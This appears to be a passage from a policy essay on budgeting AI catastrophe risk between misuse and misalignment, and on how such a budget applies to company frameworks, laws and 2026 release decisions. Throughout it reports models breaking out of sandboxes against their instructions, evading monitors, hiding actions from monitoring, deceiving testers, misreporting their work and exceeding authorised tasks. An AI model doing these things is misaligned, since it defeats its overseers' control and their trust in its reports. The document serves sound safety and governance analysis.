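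A developer with one risk budget could add a third entry for cases that involve both misuse and misalignment, so that each case is counted once. With separate caps, it would have to choose which cap those cases count against, and the convenient choice would be the one with more room. Counting them against both caps would avoid that choice, but the double counting might rule out a model whose total risk was acceptable.

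### Three designs compared

A developer or regulator could set one limit on the total, separate caps on misuse and misalignment, or a limit on the total with a cap on each part. The table compares the three for a total of 0.3 per cent and caps of 0.2 per cent:

| Misuse | Misalignment | Total | One total | Two caps | Total with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.25% | permitted | permitted | permitted |
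| 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.36% | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| 0.02% | 0.25% | 0.27% | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.27% | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

A single cap on total risk allows any trade between the two risks, so a developer with excellent safeguards against misuse could run a model with a misalignment risk of almost 0.3 per cent. Separate caps on each risk prevent this, but allow a total of up to 0.4 per cent. Lowering each cap to 0.15 per cent would limit the total to 0.3 per cent, but the developer would then have to reject the model in the first row if its misalignment risk were even slightly higher, although its total risk is only 0.25 per cent.

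A total with caps forbids everything that either of the other designs forbids. It allows some trade, because a developer with little misuse risk can use up to 0.2 per cent for misalignment instead of 0.15. It permits 78 per cent of the combinations that a single total of 0.3 per cent would permit, while two caps of 0.15 per cent permit half.

Caps can also block an improvement. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about alignment techniques that make misuse easier. Suppose such a technique reduces misalignment from 0.10 to 0.04 per cent but raises misuse from 0.19 to 0.21 per cent. The total falls from 0.29 to 0.25 per cent, but misuse is now over its cap, so both designs with caps would forbid the safer model. There may be some sense in this, because the fall in misalignment is the less certain of the two changes. If it turned out to be 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.06, the technique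 would have raised the total.

None of the designs lets a model pass if nobody can estimate its misalignment risk well. With the mean of 0.215 per cent from the earlier example, the model fails both a 0.2 per cent cap and the 0.3 per cent total. The developer can at least see from the failed cap where the problem is, whereas a failed total might lead it to spend another month on jailbreaks.

A total with a cap on each risk looks like the best of the three options, because it makes the hidden total explicit and still limits how much of one risk a developer can excuse by reducing the other. However, somebody has to justify three numbers, the total and the two caps, instead of one.

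### What developers have adopted

Developers have so far stated their risk limits mostly in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Measures against loss of control were especially underdeveloped, and companies typically described open research questions instead.

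Most of the frameworks resemble two caps, one on each risk, without numbers. Under Anthropic's February policy, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely, and another that they will not commit sabotage with irreversible consequences. These recommendations set no limit on the two risks combined. Anthropic also does not promise to follow them if other developers do not, since it believes that a careful developer who paused while others continued could leave the world less safe. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, but the latest version (3.4, July 2026) has the same main parts.

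Google DeepMind (2025) announced "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" with version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. But that version covered misalignment in a separate, exploratory section and does not appear to have set acceptance criteria for it. Version 3.1, from April 2026, combined misalignment with the risks of automated AI research, and the general risk process ends with a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, so Google DeepMind probably does not make this decision by comparing the risk with a fixed number.

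xAI did set numbers. Its August 2025 framework, as xAI (2025) described it, covered malicious use and loss of control and outlined quantitative thresholds. The one for misalignment was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from 2025, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. In any case, a developer cannot add a rate of lying to a probability of catastrophe. xAI kept the two categories in a December 2025 version. By June 2026, xAI listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks and other domains, and acknowledged that the domains may overlap.

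OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to distinguishing the risk of using a model from the risk of having it at all. When a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. But the thresholds depend on what the model can do, not on whether a user or the model itself would cause the harm, so a Critical model requires safeguards during development even if the main worry is misuse.

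OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment in internal use, but noted that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how much assurance OpenAI needed, which made the framework a weak commitment. OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and no finished version appears to have followed.

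OpenAI has meanwhile changed its procedures, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and public release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on isolation from the internet. The reviewers are in effect judging total risk at each stage, but OpenAI does not describe keeping a running total across stages or models.

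Some frameworks also allow the limit to change. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI says it would still keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A fixed budget could not include such a clause, because the total would then depend on the least careful developer.

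### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use. Internal use matters for misalignment because no customer ever used the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so the law enforces whatever limits the company has set itself, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi lists, says the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

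SB 53 applies the same threshold for catastrophic risk whether a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. But it sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be, so it doesn't provide a risk budget. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set a numerical limit on risk either.

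The European Union's code of practice covers in more detail how a company decides whether to accept a risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. METR (2025) based an example framework mainly on the code. In it, a developer identifies and analyses each risk, then decides whether to accept it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary for the code.

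The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A developer that assesses them one at a time can miss the total. If it accepted a 0.1 per cent risk in each, it would have accepted up to 0.4 per cent overall. A company is free to add the four figures itself, but it would first have to express them in the same unit.

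### Multiplying compute, autonomy and reach

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* offers a rival to adding two charges. It adapts the Basel rules to models that developers use internally and gives each model a single score:

$$\text{effective compute-at-risk} = C \times A \times R$$

C is the computation used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect if misaligned. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous model for A and its most widely deployed model for R.

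In the paper's worked example, a hypothetical research agent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has broad access to tools but cannot deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to software that other systems depend on, so R is 0.15. Multiplying the training operations by A and R gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The developer in the example has not fully disclosed what tools the agent can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values, which raise the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier, for scores above 5 × 10²⁵. The developer is therefore worse off for not disclosing. The regulator could also use the upper value for a developer whose m is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, which would give that developer a reason to let outsiders narrow the range.

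The score is used with two other measures. One counts hours of testing, weighted by how independent the testers are and how much access they have. The agent was tested for 1,680 hours, but 1,200 of those were by the developer's own team, so the weighted total is 588, short of the 1,000 required. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and the agent fails that too. The developer must then isolate the agent from most of the network, suspend its access to the shared software, stop adding users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation. All the thresholds are illustrative, and nobody appears to have tried the scheme.

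An advantage of the score over a split account is that nobody has to estimate m. Between the lowest and highest values for A and R, the score varies only about fourfold, while m varies a hundredfold. But the range is narrower because the score leaves out the hardest question, how likely the model is to be misaligned. Two models with the same computation, autonomy and reach get the same score even if one was trained far more carefully. The separate measure of consistent behaviour may catch some of the difference, though not in a model that behaves well until the stakes are high.

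The score also has no term for misuse. Reach counts the people a misaligned model could affect, not those who might abuse it, so a model with strong filters gets the same score as one with weak filters. The score could therefore replace at most the misalignment half of a split account.

A developer also could not deduct the scores from a fixed budget, because they are in units of computation, which do not convert into probabilities or deaths, and because the scale changes with the industry. If a competitor's model became twice as widely used as the previous leader, the agent's reach would fall from 0.15 to 0.075 and its score would halve, although the agent would be as dangerous as before. The paper's author considers a changing scale appropriate for overseeing a whole industry. He also concedes that critics could say his measures pile estimates on estimates and give false assurance, and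 he would use a pilot to test and correct them.

Autonomy (A) and reach (R) could still improve a split account if somebody defined their scales. Suppose a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of being misaligned, and the harm it could then do is proportional to A × R. With the example's values of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, the misalignment charge is 0.5 per cent × 0.105, or about 0.05 per cent of the harm that a model with full autonomy and reach would do. If the developer connected the model to twice as many systems, this charge would double to about 0.1 per cent, while the misuse charge would change only if the number or kind of users did. The minimum value for reach would have to be fairly high, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face nominally had almost no reach.

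## How a split account would change release and access decisions

Under a split account, a developer first deducts the per-model charge from its budget. The remainder determines how much people may use the model. If B is the budget, m the per-model charge and p the misuse risk per query, the maximum number of queries is

$$n_{\max} = \frac{B-m}{p}$$

The running example has an m of 0.1 per cent and a p of 10⁻¹⁴, both invented. With a budget of 0.3 per cent a year, the developer could allow

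$$\frac{0.003-0.001}{10^{-14}} = 2\times10^{11}$$

queries a year. A service with a billion queries a day would reach this cap after 200 days. If m alone exceeds the budget, the developer cannot run the model at all.

### Public, limited and internal access

The table compares three ways of using the model for a year. Its misalignment risks come from the full formula, in which a misaligned model has a one-in-a-billion chance (q) of causing a catastrophe on each query. The table also assumes that no employee misuses the model.

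| Access | Queries a year | Misuse risk | Misalignment risk | Total | Budget of 0.3% | Budget of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.65 × 10¹¹ | 0.36% | 0.10% | 0.46% | over | over |
| 1% of the public volume | 3.65 × 10⁹ | 0.004% | 0.097% | 0.10% | within | over |
| Internal only | 10⁹ | 0 | 0.063% | 0.06% | within | over |

Limiting use to 1 per cent of the public volume removes 99 per cent of the misuse risk but less than 3 per cent of the misalignment risk. This limit is enough to meet a budget of 0.3 per cent.

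With a budget of 0.05 per cent, even internal use is too risky. Restricting outside access cannot help, because no outside users remain. The developer would have to cut its own use to about 690 million queries. That limit depends on q, which nobody knows; if q were ten times higher, the limit would be about 69 million.

Better containment could also bring internal use within the budget. If a monitor missed only one dangerous action in a thousand, the risk from a billion internal queries would fall to 0.0001 per cent, provided the model could not evade the monitor. That is a big assumption, since GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

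Developers can also use the rule to see where safety work would help most. With the 0.3 per cent budget, halving p doubles the cap to 4 × 10¹¹ queries, more than a full year of public use, while halving m raises it only to 2.5 × 10¹¹. If m were 0.28 per cent, the cap would be 2 × 10¹⁰ queries. Halving m would raise that eightfold, while halving p would still only double it. A developer whose per-model charge is close to its budget therefore gains most from better alignment, or from better evidence of it.

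The cap is very sensitive to errors in m. If experts can say only that m lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent, the cap could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10¹¹ queries to zero. The mean from the earlier example, 0.215 per cent, would allow 85 days of public use.

A cap on queries is also a crude way to limit misuse, because it may not block attackers and ordinary users at the same rate. In the example, the cap would stop 45 per cent of queries, but it would stop a much smaller share of attacks if serious attackers are more persistent than other users.

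The developer could instead use the remainder to choose a release condition. The remaining 0.2 per cent is 55 per cent of the public misuse risk, so any condition with an exposure multiplier of up to 0.55 would fit the budget. In the cybercrime calibration by Anterola and colleagues, safety filters leave 58 per cent of the public harm, which is slightly above this limit, while vetting leaves 0.5 per cent, which is well within it.

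### When the per-model charge falls due

A developer could deduct the per-model charge at training, at first internal use or at release. Release is too late, because a model can do harm before then, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's governance framework covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around oversight. A charge with the same scope would miss some internal models.

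Deducting a model's misalignment risk from the account when the model is first used internally would fit checks that developers already make. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment, and Anthropic's August report describes a review at the same stage.

Such checks can miss important behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted on GitHub.

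OpenAI's tests before internal use had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to keep following instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines whole sessions instead of single actions. In a replay of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. A per-model charge set at first internal use would have been too low, but the pause gave OpenAI time to revise its estimate while few people were using the model.

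Some of the risk arises even earlier, during training. A model has almost no opportunity to act in pretraining, but it may run code and use tools in reinforcement learning (RL), where it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that was supposed to work offline during training on 20 September 2026 but reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

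A developer could therefore reserve an estimated charge before training, start deducting it once the model can use tools, and revise it as evidence comes in. It would have to base the estimate on the training process and experience with earlier models, since the new model would not exist yet.

A developer would have less reason to delete a bad model if it could not get any of its reserve back. Suppose it reserves 0.1 per cent, runs the model ten million times in training and tests, dislikes what it sees and deletes the model. With a q of 10⁻⁹, it has taken a risk of about 0.001 per cent, so 99 per cent of the reserve can go back into the budget. Less should go back if training was more dangerous than ordinary use, or if somebody may have stolen the weights.

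*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development. By contrast, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context. A safety case made only before release would come too late to justify the risk taken in training.

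OpenAI moved towards the earlier date in August 2026. In its statement on pacing, OpenAI required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller runs and evaluations provided more of that evidence. The statement does not use the term "safety case" or specify how much evidence would be enough.

### Charging for downloadable weights

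A developer can count queries to a hosted model and stop the service when the misuse risk budget runs out, but it can do neither after publishing the weights. It therefore has to count all expected future misuse against the budget before publishing, while it can still decide not to.

Suppose people would send a hosted model 10¹¹ queries in its first year. With the usual invented values, misuse risk is 0.1 per cent and misalignment risk is 0.1 per cent, so the total of 0.2 per cent fits a budget of 0.3 per cent. Now suppose the developer publishes the weights instead, which doubles the misuse risk for the same number of queries, and use halves every year as newer models replace this one:

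| Year | Misuse risk from published weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 0.025% |
| All later years | 0.025% |
| Total | 0.4% |

A developer who counted only the first year's risk would get a total of 0.3 per cent, including misalignment, and could publish the weights. But the next year's budget would then start with 0.1 per cent already used, and nobody could reverse that. If the developer also counts the risk from future years at release, the total is 0.5 per cent and it has to keep the weights private.

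Anterola and colleagues assume the doubling for downloadable weights. Nobody can repair the published copies after someone finds a jailbreak. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case had a month to respond to a jailbreak, but a developer who publishes the weights has to assume from the start that attackers will get around the safeguards.

The misalignment charge can change too. If the budget limits the probability of at least one catastrophe, the charge is still at most 0.1 per cent. If it limits expected harm, the charge rises, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after the first catastrophe. With 10¹¹ queries in the first year, the expected number of misalignment catastrophes goes from 0.001 to 0.1.

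Developers have a reason to wait before publishing a model, because they cannot take it back. In 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to allow more safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. A developer could also host a model for a year before publishing it. The developer would learn more about how people misuse the model, and defenders might fix the flaws the model could find, leaving attackers with less to gain from it. A year of good behaviour would be reassuring about misalignment only if the model was not waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

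### Restricting who can use a model

No developer has said that it uses a split account to make decisions. The table shows how the main decisions of 2026 would likely have affected the misuse risk and the misalignment risk counted in such an account.

| Decision | Charge for misuse | Charge for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected customers | much lower | slightly lower |
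| August: Anthropic keeps Model 2 internal | almost none | little changed |
| August: OpenAI pauses some training | little changed | lower |
| September: Anthropic gives the public Fable 5.1 and vetted users Mythos 5.1 | lower than with Mythos 5.1 for everyone | unchanged |
| September: OpenAI limits access to Astra's advanced cyber features | lower | little changed |
| September: OpenAI pauses training and internal tool use | little changed | lower |
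| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | almost none | lower |
| November: Anthropic announces a delay in training its next model | lower if the weights become harder to steal | postponed, and perhaps lower |

Fable and Mythos are the clearest case of restricting misuse alone. Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 9 November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards against misuse. Since both versions have the same weights, a split account would deduct one per-model charge for the pair and set different per-use charges for the public and for vetted users.

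A split account would also need to be updated when safeguards fail. news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports that researchers found a way around the safeguards soon after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the controls ended later that month. Under a split account, the misuse risk counted for each use of Fable 5 would have risen as soon as the bypass became known. There would have been less reason to suspend Mythos 5 if its vetted users already had access to most of what the bypass unlocked.

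Anthropic restricted access to the whole Mythos Preview model, presumably because of its skill at hacking. This reduced the risk of harm from outside use. But staff were already using the model heavily, and according to Anthropic's alignment update, it had the opportunity to take most of the dangerous actions on the company's list. The restriction therefore affected misuse risk far more than misalignment risk.

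Before it released Astra, OpenAI distinguished two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI notes that the second risk also applies to internal development. To reduce misuse, it first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to expand access for defenders later. It also made Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so the misuse risk counted per use could reasonably differ between accounts.

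In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of requests, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41 per cent. This would not justify cutting the misuse charge to a fifth, because attackers can try again and Astra gives more dangerous help when a jailbreak works.

Anthropic told Axios only that it kept Model 2 internal because the model was exploratory, and did not cite safety as a reason. Because staff use the model heavily, almost all of its misalignment risk would still count under a split account.

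### Shelving a model and pausing training

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with users.

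The faults Jain described are ordinary misbehaviour, which becomes more frequent with use, so cancelling the release would limit them. It would do little if misalignment risk were entirely fixed at training. Suppose one run in 10,000 exceeds its authorised scope, staff start 100,000 runs a day, and customers would start ten million. Release would then add a thousand such failures a day to the ten that already happen inside the company. That increase is a good reason for OpenAI's policy, also reported by Rai, of setting a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

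Cancelling the release would do much less to prevent a catastrophe such as the model taking over the developer's computers, since that could happen during internal use. A developer that shelved a model because of this risk should also restrict what the model does for the developer's own staff.

OpenAI's training pauses dealt with internal risk more directly. In August, it stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened isolation and expanded monitoring. OpenAI says it restarted its largest run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. These measures mainly lower the chance that a misaligned model can do damage. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training, which could lower the chance that the next model is misaligned.

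The September pause was broader and also covered evaluations and internal tool use by the most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October.

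The models were no better aligned after 11 days without training, so the case for a lower charge depends on whether the repairs work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A cautious developer would wait for verification before lowering the charge.

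Anthropic acted at an earlier stage. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Better security makes it harder for someone to steal the weights and misuse them. Work on alignment before training could reduce m itself, whereas restricting an existing model can only reduce the harm it does.

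WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei also wants rules that block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. His proposal resembles the first step of the decision rule, which bars a developer from running a model whose per-model charge exceeds the budget, but he would set the limit by capability rather than by estimated risk.

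None of these decisions came with a published figure for the risk avoided or the risk that remained, which a split account would have required. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have had to say how far the model fell short of the required standard, and whether fewer users or narrower permissions could have been enough to meet it.

### Few heavily used models or many lightly used ones

With a per-model charge of 0.1 per cent and a per-use charge of 10⁻¹⁴, adding a model uses as much of the risk budget as 100 billion queries. A developer with a budget of 0.3 per cent a year could run one model for 200 billion queries, or two models for 100 billion queries in total. Three models would use the whole budget and leave none for queries. Developers would therefore have an incentive to concentrate use on a few models.

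A developer with fewer models can examine each one more closely and build up a longer record on it. But if everybody uses the same model, one jailbreak works everywhere. The developer may also have no sufficiently different model to use as a monitor.

The incentive is weaker when models share the causes of their misalignment. If nine tenths of each model's risk is common to all of them, three models together carry a risk of 0.12 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent, which leaves room for 180 billion queries. A developer that wants to run many models would therefore benefit from exaggerating how similar they are.

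Counting the full 0.1 per cent for every brief experiment would also make it hard to compare training methods, including those meant to improve alignment.

Exempting small experiments would create a loophole, because a developer could spread a billion queries over a thousand variants and none of the variants would count. If the variants' chances of misalignment were independent, the total risk would be about 0.1 per cent, more than the 0.063 per cent from sending all the queries to one model. The account could instead assign each variant a misalignment risk according to its use, up to the full amount for one model, and add up these risks.

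The rule could also encourage developers to keep their strongest models internal. If the account treats internal misuse as zero, then once the per-model charge for misalignment is counted, more internal use adds nothing to the developer's total. But internal use may give a misaligned model its most dangerous opportunities to cause harm, so the charge should rise whenever the developer gives the model more access.

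As a limit on internal use, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei also called for risk assessments to cover models that leading developers use internally. The 14-day delay gives evaluators time to find problems before the model can affect its successors, though it does not by itself reduce the model's misalignment.

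### Updates, new models and new products

Counting misalignment risk for each new model gives developers a reason to call a new model an update. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like a small revision of GPT-6 Astra, but its behaviour was different enough for OpenAI to cancel the release.

Anthropic's models show that a minor version can also be much better behaved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. These are the shares in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

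| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate fell almost sevenfold between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so an assessment of the older version would have been badly out of date for the newer one. Anthropic still rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low". Suspicion of being in a test was more common in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in other recent Claude models, which makes their results harder to apply to real use. news.at reports possible signs of such suspicion in up to 43 per cent of automated behaviour tests.

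When a new version runs alongside its predecessor, a fairer rule would count only the risk that the new version does not share with it. Independent evaluators would have to estimate the shared risk, because the developer benefits from a high estimate.

If every retrained version counted as a new model with its own full misalignment risk, a developer that discovered a dangerous habit in a model might leave it uncorrected to avoid adding to its total. When a better-behaved version replaces an old one, the account should therefore stop counting risk from future use of the old version and base the replacement's risk on evidence about the replacement itself.

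A new product can raise misalignment risk without a new model. On 29 September, OpenAI updated Astra's system card to include "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. If the weights are the same, there is no new disposition to count. But an always-on agent may have more opportunities to act on a bad disposition than a chatbot that answers one question at a time, so the misalignment risk counted for Astra could still rise.

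### The cost of capping use

In the worked example, the cap would stop 165 billion queries a year, nearly all of them harmless. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on the value of those queries. If a catastrophe would do a trillion dollars of damage, a misuse risk of 10⁻¹⁴ per query amounts to one cent of expected harm. Many queries are worth more than that to the people who send them.

The developer could add the cent to the price instead. At Fable 5.2's standard rate of $40 per million output tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs four cents, so the extra cent would raise its price by 25%. People who valued their queries at less than the new price would stop sending them. But a price does not guarantee that the total risk stays within the budget, and an extra cent would hardly deter an attacker who expects to steal millions.

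Targeted safeguards usually sacrifice fewer benefits than a cap. Fable 5's classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests, along with many harmless ones that fall within what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests from defenders. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, so the user still gets some help. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, a developer can restore some of the lost benefits without increasing misuse risk.

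Reducing misalignment risk also has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. Its safeguards for Astra may also interrupt legitimate work, particularly when an agent runs for a long time.

Some of the uses lost to a cap would have reduced risk. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 in successive scans of Firefox. A cap that kept defenders from running such scans would leave flaws for attackers to find. Anthropic lets its enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through a security product that scans their code and tracks repairs, even if they have not joined its cybersecurity verification programme. This arrangement limits what people can do with the model rather than how often they use it.

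Competition can also undo the benefit of a cap. If all 165 billion queries went to a competitor with three times the misuse risk per query, the cap would avoid a risk of 0.165 per cent at one company and add 0.495 per cent at another. Amodei describes a six-week delay as substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that follows the rule alone bears all the losses from its restraint, even if its customers and their share of the misuse risk move to a competitor.
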